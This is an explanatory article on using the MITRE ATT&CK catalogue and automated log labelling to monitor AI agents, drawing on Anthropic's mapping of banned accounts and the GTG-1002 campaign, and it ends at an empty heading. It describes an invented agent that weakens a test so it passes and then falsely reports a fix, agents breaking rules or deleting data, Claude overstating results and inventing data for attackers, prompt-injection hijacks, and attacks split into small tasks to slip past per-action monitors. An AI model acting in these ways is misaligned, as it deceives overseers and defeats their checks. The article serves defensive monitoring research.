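# Using attacker technique catalogues such as MITRE ATT&amp;CK to monitor AI agents for misbehavior

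## Attacker technique catalogues and the records an agent leaves

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what intruders do when they break into computer networks and work inside them. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, revises it twice a year. Security teams use it as a shared vocabulary. When an analyst writes "T1003" in a report, a colleague at another company will understand that someone extracted login secrets from an operating system. Security teams also use it as a list of things to detect. Vendors tag their alarms with ATT&CK identifiers, and defenders calculate their "coverage", the share of entries for which they have at least one detection rule.

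The catalogue may also help defenders monitor AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and call outside services while it works on a task, often with nobody watching each step. Its activity leaves the same kinds of trace on a computer as an intruder's, such as records of programs started, files opened and network connections made. An agent that acts against its instructions might therefore trigger alerts in security tools that companies already have. Whether it does depends on what ATT&CK describes and which records of the agent's activity the defender has.

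### The structure of ATT&CK

ATT&CK began as a common list of intruder behavior that two teams needed for a MITRE research project (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018, *MITRE ATT&CK*). To test detection, one team imitated known intruders on a closely monitored part of MITRE's own network while the other tried to spot them. The first public release, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

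MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the levels. A tactic is the intruder's immediate goal, such as gaining credentials. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as dumping credentials from the operating system (T1003). A sub-technique is a narrower variant, such as reading them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. A procedure is a specific implementation that someone has used in a real intrusion. Strom and colleagues give the example of APT28, a Russian state hacking group, using the scripting tool PowerShell to inject code into LSASS and scrape its memory. PowerShell, process injection and LSASS memory each have their own entry, so a single procedure can carry several labels.

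Most ATT&CK entries come from published threat intelligence and incident reports. MITRE also admits some methods from offensive research if they closely resemble what intruders already do. This keeps the catalogue realistic but limits what it covers. Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and they define the catalogue's subject as the behavior of external adversaries. An agent that a company has installed on its own machines is not an external adversary, and it may do harmful things that no intruder has ever had a use for.

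The labels also depend on the intruder's purpose. In an example from Strom and colleagues, deleting files to avoid notice is labeled File Deletion, while deleting them to cause damage is labeled Data Destruction. The operating system records a deletion in both cases, so whoever assigns the label has to infer the purpose from other evidence.

The Enterprise part of ATT&CK, which covers ordinary computers, networks and cloud services, is the one that applies to most agents. Separate parts cover mobile devices and industrial control systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives the size of Enterprise in version 20, released on 13 October 2026, and *Updates* (2025) gives the figures for version 18, from a year earlier.

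| Enterprise ATT&CK | Version 18 (October 2025) | Version 20 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 14 | 15 |
| Techniques | 216 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 479 |
| Detection strategies | 691 | 703 |
| Analytics | 1,739 | 1,770 |
| Data components | 106 | 106 |

The extra tactic appeared in April 2026, when version 19 split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE's April *Updates*, 2026). It does not reflect a new goal among intruders. The lower half of the table covers detection, and its terms are easiest to understand by following one entry all the way down.

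### From a name to a rule

ATT&CK lists Credentials In Files (T1552.001) under the tactic of credential access. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) defines it as searching local disks and shared drives for files that hold credentials insecurely, such as configuration files containing passwords. The entry includes several dozen procedure examples. The group TeamTNT searched for unprotected Amazon cloud keys, and the Shai-Hulud malware harvested cloud keys and tokens from the files where developer tools usually store them. In another example, from a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the intruder used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to extract authentication certificates from configuration files on compromised systems.

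A computer cannot match a definition of this kind against a log, so MITRE added two kinds of object for that purpose in ATT&CK version 18. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) describes detection strategies as high-level approaches to detecting particular techniques, and analytics as the platform-specific part. The strategy for Credentials In Files, DET0307, has five analytics that together cover Windows, Linux, macOS, containers and cloud services.

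The Linux analytic, AN0857, describes an unusual or non-administrator account that reads a file of credentials and then tries to log in to a machine over SSH, the standard tool for remote logins. MITRE's *Detect Access to Unsecured Credential Files Across Platforms* (2025) lists the data components, or types of recorded event, that the analytic needs. File Access comes from auditd, the Linux audit service, which can record each time a program opens a given file. Command Execution also comes from auditd and covers commands such as `grep` or `cat` on files with password fields. Logon Session Creation comes from the system's login records. The defender sets which words in a file count as signs of a credential, which users to watch, and how much time may pass between the read and the login.

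With those choices made, an engineer can write the rule as a query that finds file reads matching the pattern, made by the chosen accounts and followed soon afterwards by a successful SSH login. If an agent reads a matching file but no login follows, the analytic is not complete. An agent also often runs under the account of the developer who started it, so the account will look neither anomalous nor unauthorized.

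Commercial rules may cover a different part of the same technique. *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd*, a rule from the security monitoring company Elastic, focuses on a suspicious process opening the file and leaves later use of the credential for the analyst to investigate. Elastic advises the analyst to confirm whether the actor should be reading that path, which the file-open event does not show. The rule's source text, reproduced on detection.fyi, cites T1552.001 and sets a risk score of 73. It also warns that accounts that run automated software tests can match the rule when they read a copied credentials file.

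Some of the 703 detection strategies do not provide a ready-made detection rule. MITRE's *Detection of Credentials* (2025) covers intruders who collect a target's login details before an attack. Its one analytic is mostly a warning that this activity may be very common, produce many false alarms and take place where the target cannot see it. MITRE suggests concentrating on related stages, such as the break-in.

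### Transcript and system log

An agent's work leaves two records, a transcript and a system log. The transcript comes from the program that runs the agent and contains the prompts, the agent's written reasoning, and each tool call with its result. The system log comes from the operating system, the network or the cloud service and contains events such as process starts, file opens, outgoing connections and account logins. The ATT&CK analytics for Credentials In Files use only the system log.

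Only the transcript contains the task. It can show, for example, that a user asked for a database migration, that the instructions ruled out the production server, and that the agent wrote a reason for connecting to that server anyway. It also shows content, such as the text of a file the agent read or the exact lines it changed. A standard file-open event, by contrast, gives a path, a process, an account and a time, and a network log typically gives the destination and number of bytes for an encrypted upload.

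The transcript also has gaps, because it covers only what passes through the agent's tools. If the agent runs a build script, the transcript may show one command and a few lines of output while the script starts dozens of processes, downloads packages and opens connections. With suitable logging, the system log records each of these events. The agent also writes part of the transcript. Its reasoning may leave out what drove an action, and its closing message may claim a success that never happened. Tool results are better evidence than the agent's own account, and operating system events are better still, since an agent without administrator rights normally cannot rewrite them.

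Neither record is complete by default. Linux does not log every file read unless an administrator sets up audit rules for it, and Elastic lists such audit rules among the requirements for its own detection rules. A company's security team usually has the system logs from its laptops and servers, but the transcripts may be in a developer's home directory or with the agent's vendor. To join the two records, someone has to match times, process identifiers and command lines. When the developer and the agent share an account, the parent process may be the only sign of which of them ran a command.

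### Misuse, hijack and misbehavior

An agent can cause harm through misuse, a hijack or misbehavior. In misuse, a person uses the agent to do harm, as the intruder in the Claude Code campaign did. In a hijack, an outsider redirects an agent that someone else is using for honest work, for example by planting instructions in a web page the agent will read. In misbehavior, the agent acts against the instructions or limits set by the people it works for, without an outsider causing it. Misbehavior does not require a motive, so an agent that deletes a database because it discounted a clear warning has misbehaved.

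ATT&CK fits misuse and hijack better than misbehavior, because it describes human adversaries with goals and misbehavior involves no such adversary. Its newest entries also describe what such adversaries do. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) lists prompt injection (planting instructions for a model in its input) and data theft through AI agents among the additions in version 20. A defender who uses ATT&CK for misbehavior applies descriptions of intruders to the agent because some of the actions look alike.

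Misuse by a user, hijacking by a planted instruction and misbehavior the agent chose itself can look the same in the system log. If an agent reads a credentials file, the event has the same path and process in all three cases. The transcript usually gives a better indication, because the request appears in the user's prompt in a case of misuse and in a tool result in a case of hijacking. A company might respond to misuse by suspending the user, to hijacking by removing the planted text, and to the agent's own misbehavior by changing its permissions or no longer using the model.

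### Measuring an alarm

Coverage is a weak measure of how well an alarm works. Strom and colleagues give the example of `ipconfig.exe`, a Windows command that displays network settings. Intruders run it to learn where they are in a network, so it falls under a discovery technique. Support staff also run it all the time, so an alarm on every use would go off too often. The alarm would also miss an intruder who gets the same details through PowerShell, but the technique would still count as covered.

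An invented example shows how other measures of performance differ. Suppose a company's agents open 1,000 configuration files in a day and 10 of these reads are harmful. The base rate, the share of all events that are harmful whether or not they raise an alarm, is 1 percent. A rule raises an alarm on 8 of the 10 harmful reads, a detection rate of 80 percent. It also raises an alarm on 99 of the 990 harmless reads, a false positive rate of 10 percent. Of the 107 alarms the security team receives, 8 point to something harmful, so the rule's precision is about 7 percent. Analysts working through a queue of alarms notice this figure most. Precision depends on the other three figures through Bayes' theorem, so an alarm rule that is useful in one setting can be tiresome in another.

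Some harmless alarms come from a badly written rule, such as one that matches any file with "password" in its name and so fires on a written password policy. Others are benign triggers, where the rule matched what its author intended but the activity was legitimate. The automated tests in Elastic's warning are an example, since a process really did open a credentials file. Correcting a badly written rule removes the false alarms it causes. A benign trigger needs either an exception, which an intruder could use to avoid detection, or more information about who was supposed to do what.

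### An invented session

An engineer gives a coding agent on a Linux machine one instruction, which is to repair a failing test in a billing program. The test checks that an invoice adds up to 120, but the program returns 100. The agent takes four actions.

| Action | Line in the transcript | Event in the system log | Technique in version 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the test from a shell | Tool call with the test command; the result reports one failure, 100 instead of 120 | Process creation: the agent's program starts `bash`, which starts the test runner | T1059.004, Unix Shell (Execution) |
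| Reads a settings file | Tool call `cat config/staging.env`; the result includes a database password | Process creation for `cat`, and a file-open event for that path | T1552.001, Credentials In Files (Credential Access) |
| Uploads the test log | Tool call in which `curl` posts `test.log` to a public text-sharing site | Process creation for `curl`, and an outbound encrypted connection to the site | T1567.003, Exfiltration to Text Storage Sites (Exfiltration) |
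| Edits the test | Edit call that changes "total equals 120" to "total is a number"; the next run passes | File modification in the test directory by the agent's program | None |

The first label would apply to nearly everything a coding agent does on Linux, because the agent usually acts through the shell. The Linux analytic in MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020) is narrower. It describes shells started in remote sessions, by unauthorized users or from inside another script interpreter, followed by suspicious commands and then network discovery or signs of persistence. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of Unix Shell Execution* (2025) uses process, network and login events to detect this sequence. Many coding agents are themselves Python or JavaScript programs that start shells, so ordinary sessions could meet the first condition, but a test run does not produce the later steps.

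The second action is less clear. Programs often need a database password to run their tests, so the engineer may have expected the agent to open that file, or the project's instructions may have barred it from the `config` directory. T1552.001 is the correct label in both cases. MITRE's Linux analytic would not fully match, because nobody logged in over SSH afterwards, but a rule that fires on the read alone could raise an alarm if its list of sensitive files included this one.

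The choice of catalogue entry affects whether the upload raises an alarm. The Linux analytic for the parent technique, T1567, in MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) describes programs such as `curl` reading large sets of files and sending unusually large amounts of data, so it would probably miss the upload of one short log. The analytic for the sub-technique, in MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2023), fits better because it describes a file read followed by a `curl` upload to a text-sharing site. The same entry notes that developers commonly use these sites to share code.

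MITRE defines the exfiltration tactic as "The adversary is trying to steal data." Nothing in the system log establishes that the agent was trying to steal data. It may have posted the log file to give the engineer a link, which would be careless if the file contained the password and harmless otherwise. The transcript could show what the file contained and whether the engineer had permitted uploads. It could also reveal a hijack, if the test output included planted text telling the agent to post the file.

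The last action, weakening a test, most plainly defeats the engineer's purpose, and ATT&CK has no entry for it. The nearest is Stored Data Manipulation, T1565.001. MITRE's *Data Manipulation* (2020) describes intruders who alter stored data to influence outcomes or hide activity. One of its examples is SUNSPOT, malware that swapped a source file while the company SolarWinds was building its software. That description could be stretched to cover the edited test, but the detection advice still wouldn't fit. The Linux analytic covers places such as database directories, system logs and mail stores, and unexpected ways of changing them, whereas writing to a test file in its own project is part of a coding agent's normal work.

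A defender could have a working rule for all 227 techniques and still get no alert about this edit. The transcript and the project's version history both show the old line and the new one, but a reviewer still has to judge whether the change was legitimate. Tests are sometimes wrong, and if the correct total had been 100 all along, changing the expected figure to 100 would have been a proper fix. Changing the test to accept any number is not a proper fix, and if the agent then reports that it has fixed the program, that report is false.

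## Anthropic's mapping of 832 banned accounts onto ATT&amp;CK

The largest published mapping of AI-assisted activity to ATT&CK covers people who misused a model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity with Claude, its language model. All 13,873 recorded observations fitted existing ATT&CK entries. That result depends a good deal on how the researchers collected their data, so it is less encouraging than it looks for anyone who hopes to use the catalogue as a list of detection targets.

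### How the study assigned labels and scores

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team. It banned more accounts for cyber misuse that year, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to support a mapping. For each account, they summarized the activity, extracted the techniques described in the summary, and matched these to version 18 of ATT&CK, the current version at the time. The labels are based on activity on Anthropic's own services, a record much closer to a transcript than to a system log.

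One observation can stand for quite different events. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security breaches by the telecommunications company Verizon, used an earlier cut of the same data, with 793 accounts. It notes that the data include both people who had Claude write code for a technique and people who had it carry the technique out. An account labelled Process Injection (T1055), which means running code inside another program's process, may only have received source code in a chat window. Endpoint software on a victim's computer would have nothing to detect until somebody ran the code.

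Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts. Threat, worth up to 35 points, covers how clear the person's malicious intent was, their technical skill, their efforts to avoid detection and any outside intelligence about them. Claude graded technical skill from the person's prompts and tool use. Vulnerability, also worth up to 35, covers how much the model could enable the harm and which interface the person used, with the API and Claude Code scoring highest. Impact, worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences, as judged by Anthropic's automated classifiers and investigators.

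Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that the score would still be meaningful when one part was missing or unclear. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. If this case scored 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact (invented figures), the product would be 0 and the sum 50. In another, a person openly sets out to build malware and succeeds, but has no known victim yet. Anthropic wants to notice both cases early. The drawback is that the score ranks how much attention a case deserves without predicting whether an attack will succeed.

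### What the accounts used Claude for

The observations covered 482 distinct techniques, counting sub-techniques, and all 14 tactics. A few came from the Mobile part of ATT&CK, but Enterprise entries made up 99 percent of observations. For comparison, Enterprise version 18 alone lists 691 techniques and sub-techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, counted the same way.

| ATT&CK entry | What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
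|---|---|---|
| Malware Development (T1587.001) | Writing and refining malicious programs | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | Disguising code so that security tools don't recognize it | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | Gathering data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) | Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% |
| Process Injection (T1055) | Writing code that runs inside legitimate processes | 30.3% |
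| Lateral movement (a whole tactic) | Moving from one machine to others inside a network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of this work is preparation for an attack. People usually write malware on their own computers, where the eventual victim has no sensors, so the most common label in the data is also one of the least useful for endpoint detection rules. Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact, which mostly happen on the victim's machines, together made up only 8.7 percent of observations.

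To check how unusual the techniques were, Verizon counted how many programs in MITRE's list of malicious software and hacking tools use each one. The median was 55 programs. Fewer than 2.5 percent of observations involved a technique with one known program or none. Verizon concludes that AI was mainly helping people automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect. This supports relying on existing detection rules, provided that the activity reaches a machine where the rules run.

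### Technique counts and risk

The number of techniques an account used, once a sign of a capable intruder, was only weakly related to its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, so the count accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in scores. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The choice of interface did not distinguish riskier accounts either. About 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and people who used only the chat interface had similar scores to those who used only coding tools.

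The type of technique was more informative. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues found no other technique with comparable predictive power. Three techniques were each three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group: stealing credentials from the operating system (T1003), logging in to other machines through remote services (T1021), and planting web shells (T1505.003), which are small scripts that let an intruder control a web server.

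These comparisons use Anthropic's own score as the measure of risk, so they show how well a label agrees with Anthropic's judgment rather than with the damage somebody did. Some of the agreement may also be circular, because Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells as carrying the highest risk weight per actor in their scoring. They did test for circularity in technical skill. When they removed skill from the score, the ranking of all 832 accounts barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96) and the top six stayed in the same order. That test does not show whether lateral movement would predict harm if harm were measured without considering techniques.

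Even if the association is real, a perfect detector for lateral movement would have flagged only 54 of the 832 accounts.

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Almost all of that rise must have been in the medium band, since Verizon reports that fewer than 1 percent of the 793 accounts in its subset were rated high or critical. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection by Anthropic may have contributed to the rise. They also saw a shift toward using Claude for work inside networks, with account discovery up 8.9 percent and phishing down 8.6 percent.

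### GTG-1002

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. This is Anthropic's name for the group behind the campaign that MITRE lists as an example of Credentials In Files. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted roughly 30 organizations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

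The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux with built-in security testing tools, and connected more tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model access to outside programs. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs, such as scanners and password crackers. The group built its own scaffolding, software that split an intrusion into small tasks, assigned them to several instances of Claude, tracked the results and moved the operation to its next phase.

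Claude, running inside this scaffolding, exploited a flaw in a public web server that let it pass commands into the victim's internal cloud network. It collected SSH keys and cloud access tokens, used them to reach other systems, and compressed tens of thousands of internal records so they could be stolen. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, while the human operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

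The technique count reflects very little of this. Guru and colleagues mapped GTG-1002 to 30 techniques across 13 tactics, which is comparable to dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

MITRE has published its own mapping of the same campaign, with 26 entries. Guru and colleagues mention three techniques that MITRE's list lacks: remote login over SSH (T1021.004), exploitation of remote services (T1210) and archiving of collected data (T1560). The first two are lateral movement techniques. MITRE's list has none from that tactic, although its description of the campaign mentions lateral movement. Lateral movement was the label that best marked high-risk accounts in Anthropic's data, but MITRE's list omits it for the account with the highest score. Some of the difference may arise because MITRE usually works from published reports, while Anthropic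 could see the activity itself. A monitoring system would still treat the campaign differently depending on which list it used.

### Three behaviors without an ID

Guru and colleagues argue that the most dangerous part of GTG-1002's work has no ATT&CK identifier. They name three behaviors.

In autonomous chaining, the AI system carries an operation from one stage to the next, using the results of a scan to run an exploit and then the exploit to search for credentials. ATT&CK has entries for each of these steps but none for the link between them. MITRE's mapping puts some of this under Compromise Infrastructure: Server (T1584.004), where it notes that the group's servers coordinated several tools at once and kept the state of the campaign between sessions. An analyst looking for AI orchestration would be unlikely to search there.

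Another missing behavior is choosing the next move in real time. Once inside a network, Claude found administration portals, databases and logging servers, and decided which to probe without waiting for an operator. It also changed its approach when it met systems that nobody had planned for, such as a process for signing software containers. An intruder running a fixed script could receive the same labels. The two would differ in the order of their actions and in how those actions changed after a surprise.

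Execution without a human is the behavior that ATT&CK comes closest to covering. MITRE's mapping includes Automated Collection (T1119), with a note that Claude gathered and processed data without human direction. But the label also fits a simple scheduled script. Execution was also only partly autonomous in this case, because human operators approved the move from scanning to exploitation, authorized the use of stolen credentials and directed the final download.

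All three describe how actions fit together and who decided on them, which a label on a single action cannot show. Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing techniques, and Anthropic was discussing this with MITRE when the study came out. ATT&CK version 20 has since added some AI-related techniques.

Orchestration may soon stop distinguishing dangerous intruders from ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of actor the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common the practice is among everyone who misuses AI.

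### Why every observation fitted

The mapping is complete partly because of the method. Anthropic had already judged the accounts malicious, and the researchers kept only those whose activity they could map. They then searched each summary for techniques. A banned user might also have asked Claude to fix a typing error, explain a manual or invent a cover story for a colleague. The extraction step would exclude any of these requests that had no ATT&CK entry, so they would not be among the 13,873 observations.

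Guru and colleagues noticed the three missing behaviors and considered them more important than the technique counts, but still reported that every observation had a place in the catalogue. Both can be true because the study counted only techniques as observations. Verizon makes a related point about its count of rare techniques. Its analysis is limited to ATT&CK, so "rare" means uncommon within the catalogue, and a wholly new technique would not show up.

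The 832-account study can't be used to calculate what share of actions match no technique in the catalogue. In a fairer test, researchers would sample actions from the transcripts before deciding whether any counted as a technique, try to label each one, and report the share they couldn't label.

The mapping also cannot provide a false positive rate, because it includes no harmless accounts for comparison. Nearly 65 percent of the banned accounts used Claude to obfuscate code or data (T1027), using methods such as base64, a standard way of writing data as plain text that programmers use every day for ordinary reasons. The precision of an alarm on T1027 would therefore depend on how many harmless accounts also match it, and harmless agents do match ATT&CK techniques. Anthropic runs a verification program so that security professionals can keep using its models for work that both attackers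 and defenders do.

The detection rate is unknown because the data include only people whom Anthropic caught. Those who escaped notice may have used different techniques or spread their work over more accounts.

### From misuse to misbehavior

The study covers people who set out to do harm, so its percentages do not apply to agents that act against their instructions. For example, it provides no evidence that a company's misbehaving agent would be likely to write malware.

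The weakness of technique counts probably carries over to monitoring AI agents. An agent that spends a day moving a company's software to new servers will start shells, read configuration files, list accounts and open remote connections, so it can collect many technique labels while doing what it was told. Another agent might break an explicit rule with a single command. A monitor that ranked sessions by the number of different techniques would rank the obedient agent as more suspicious than the one that broke the rule.

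Giving more weight to techniques from the later stages of an attack is worth testing on agents, but the right weights would depend on the agent's job. A coding agent rarely has a good reason to extract login credentials from the operating system's memory, so an alarm for T1003 could be informative. Remote login over SSH is routine for an agent that manages servers but odd for one asked to correct a spreadsheet.

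GTG-1002 also shows a weakness in any monitor that judges one action at a time. Anthropic found that each small task looked legitimate on its own, and the group had split up the work partly for that reason. Scaffolding for legitimate work also splits up large jobs, because they are easier to handle in pieces. If one instance of a company's agent finds a password and another uses it on a server the agent was told not to access, a reviewer has to read the two transcripts together to see what happened.

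The three behaviors without an ID are much less useful as signs of misbehavior, because companies install agents to chain steps together, choose what to do next and work without a person watching. New IDs for these behaviors would help analysts describe an outside intruder, but they would match almost every session on a machine where an approved agent works.

The first part of the risk score, threat, would need to be replaced for misbehaving agents. It measures a person's intent and skill, but whether an agent's action broke the limits it was working under is more relevant. Adding the parts together does suit misbehavior, because the score can stay high when nobody intended any harm.

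Claude frequently overstated its findings to GTG-1002's operators and occasionally made up data. It also claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. None of the 26 entries in MITRE's mapping covers this behavior. The nearest, Local Accounts (T1078.003), records that Claude tested stolen credentials on the devices it found. A failed login can appear in a system log, but the claim that the credentials worked is in what Claude wrote to the operators.

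## Experiments in labelling recorded actions with techniques

The mapping of Anthropic's banned accounts started from summaries of activity that investigators had already judged malicious. A monitor has to start from the raw events that a machine logs while an agent works, and there are too many of these to label by hand, so a program has to do it. Programs can now do this fairly well for short attacks that someone has already located. They are much worse at picking a single exact label and at recognizing harmless activity.

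### Trace2ATT&CK, step by step

*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2ATT&CK, a system that maps Linux events to ATT&CK techniques. It records the events with Tracee, an open-source tool based on eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. The events include program starts, file opens, renames and deletions, and incoming and outgoing network connections. Each event includes the identity of the process and its parent.

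The software first builds a provenance graph, a map of which processes started which others, ran which commands, accessed which files and contacted which addresses. It finds the shell where the attack began and keeps everything that descends from it. In the tests, each command led to 24 program starts on average, so this step recovers many actions that the intruder never typed.

The software then reduces the graph to processes and commands, since the commands usually contain the relevant file names and addresses. The result is called an execution graph. The software marks repeated commands with a count, and if the text still exceeds 15,000 characters, it keeps only each program's name and options.

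A language model reads this text and returns five candidate labels, ranked by confidence. Each has a tactic, a technique, a sub-technique where the evidence supports one, and a written reason. One version of the system also includes the full list of technique names and IDs in the prompt, and another adds the most relevant passages from ATT&CK.

For test data, Lupinacci and colleagues ran 347 Linux tests from Atomic Red Team, a public library of scripts that each carry out one ATT&CK technique. The library supplies the correct label for each test, and the researchers masked any technique IDs in the commands. Only 166 tests finished. The other 181 failed, for example because a program was missing or the account lacked permission. Such logs can contain passwords, so the system is meant for models that a company runs on its own hardware. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5, a cloud model from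 June 2026, as a reference.

| Model | Correct technique among five candidates | Correct sub-technique among five candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (cloud) | 90.9% | 74.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b (best local model) | 66.6% | 46.3% |
| gemma-4-31b-it (local) | 65.4% | 32.2% |
| deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-32b (local) | 37.2% | 12.2% |

The local models in the table were given passages from ATT&CK to help them. The figures count a hit anywhere in the top five candidates, so they overstate how well a monitor that must attach one label would do. The researchers also published an average rank score for each local model, in which a correct first candidate counts as 1, a correct second as 1/2, and so on down to 1/5. The average for gpt-oss-120b is about 0.51, which, combined with its hit rate, implies that its first candidate was correct in 35 to 47 percent of tests.

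The same model found the technique in 68.5 percent of failed tests and 64.5 percent of completed ones. It found the exact sub-technique in 31 percent of failed tests and 60 percent of completed ones. An agent's blocked attempt may therefore still leave enough evidence for a broad label.

When the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b the raw logs instead of the graph, more than half of the logs exceeded their limit on input length, and the model assigned a correct technique to only 16 percent of all tests.

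Every model made some clerical errors, giving the right technique name with the wrong ID or the reverse. Adding the official list to the prompt raised the technique hit rate by 6.4 points on average. Sibling sub-techniques were harder to tell apart because an interrupted attack may never reach the step that distinguishes them. Lupinacci and colleagues also warn that techniques from different tactics can look alike, such as Ingress Tool Transfer (T1105), which brings a tool into a network, and Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol (T1048), which takes data out.

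The experiment leaves out some of the hardest parts of monitoring. The system must be given the time of the attack in advance, and every session in the data is an attack with one correct label. The prompt requires five candidates, so the model cannot answer that no attack happened. The results therefore provide no false positive rate.

### Why one operation fits several techniques

An agent that runs `curl` produces a program start and an outgoing connection whether it downloads a tool (T1105) or uploads a file (T1048). The correct label depends on the direction of the transfer, which may be clear from the command's options. But if a Python script makes the transfer itself, the log of program starts contains only the script's name.

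Even a correct label may not show whether anything is wrong. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025), a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, calls a technique ambiguous if its observable traces cannot show whether the intent was malicious. One example is System Network Configuration Discovery (T1016), which covers `ipconfig`. To help judge intent, the project recommends considering intelligence about who is attacking similar organizations, other techniques seen around the same time, and details such as the account, command, hour and machine involved.

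Some of this context is less useful when the actor is an agent, because an agent often shares its developer's account, may work at any hour, and does not appear in intelligence about outside attackers. A follow-up paper, *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026), scores log sources on six qualities, including how much they reveal about intent and how hard it is to evade a detection based on them. An agent's transcript would probably score well on intent but less well on evasion, since the agent writes part of it.

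### Error rates in other tests

*A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tests labelling on reports from a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs suspicious software and records what it does. Two analysts agreed on 254 technique labels across 45 reports. Three language models and Sigma, an open library of detection rules, then labelled the same reports.

| Labeller | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Missed labels | Share of its labels that were correct |
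|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 227 | 161 | 27 | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 102 | 53 | 66% |
| GLM 5.2 | 186 | 74 | 68 | 72% |
| Sigma rules | 37 | 160 | 217 | 19% |

Opus found almost nine in ten of the techniques, but about two in five of its labels were wrong. The models sometimes named techniques without evidence in the report. All three models also missed Masquerading (T1036), which means disguising something malicious as legitimate, though the analysts had found it in 21 reports. The Sigma rules were at a disadvantage because they were applied to a translated version of the reports, and many of the rules look for command lines that this kind of malware may not produce.

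Sandbox reports contain malware by design, whereas most of what a company's agent does is harmless. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier models on Linux and Windows logs from 51 scenarios, 15 of which contained no attack. Some of the 15 were programming, software installation or system administration. One task was to find persistence (ways of keeping access to a machine) and name the ATT&CK technique.

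Several models did well at finding stolen data leaving a machine, but on the other tasks the models frequently reported harmless activity as an attack. Larger models were not always better. Odd names and large numbers of events seemed to trigger the false alarms. Coding agents create many oddly named temporary files and run commands quickly, so they would probably trigger false alarms too.

Niloy, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs*, trained three small language models on Windows system, network and browser logs, and tested separately whether they could detect suspicious activity and whether they could identify the techniques involved. The models told normal from suspicious groups of seven events with 90 to 97 percent accuracy, but the best of them got the techniques exactly right only 42 percent of the time. The detection accuracy may be less impressive than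 it looks, because 800 of the 870 recorded sessions were harmless. If the groups of events had the same mix, a program that always answered "normal" would score 92 percent.

Earlier results for shell commands also depend on how specific the labels are. *SoK* (2025), a survey of language models and honeypots (decoy machines that record intruders), reports that GPT-4 was 72 percent accurate at labelling logs with techniques. LogPrécis, a smaller trained model, exceeded 90 percent, but it only labelled each command with a tactic, and there are far fewer tactics than techniques.

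The kind of record also limits what a labeller can find. In *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, Hans, Marsella and colleagues (2025) gave a model only network logs, with encrypted contents, from a two-day hacking exercise. The tactics it named usually matched labels based on the attackers' own notes. It detected more than 90 percent of the early stages visible from outside the machines, but often missed activity inside them, such as credential theft.

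The labels treated as correct are themselves uncertain. People labelling sentences from threat reports for *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (Ryan, Noor and colleagues, 2026) reached an agreement of 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Commercial security products also differ in how they label the same activity.

None of these tests used transcripts of agents doing ordinary work, so the error rate there could be quite different.

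### Agents imitating known hacking groups

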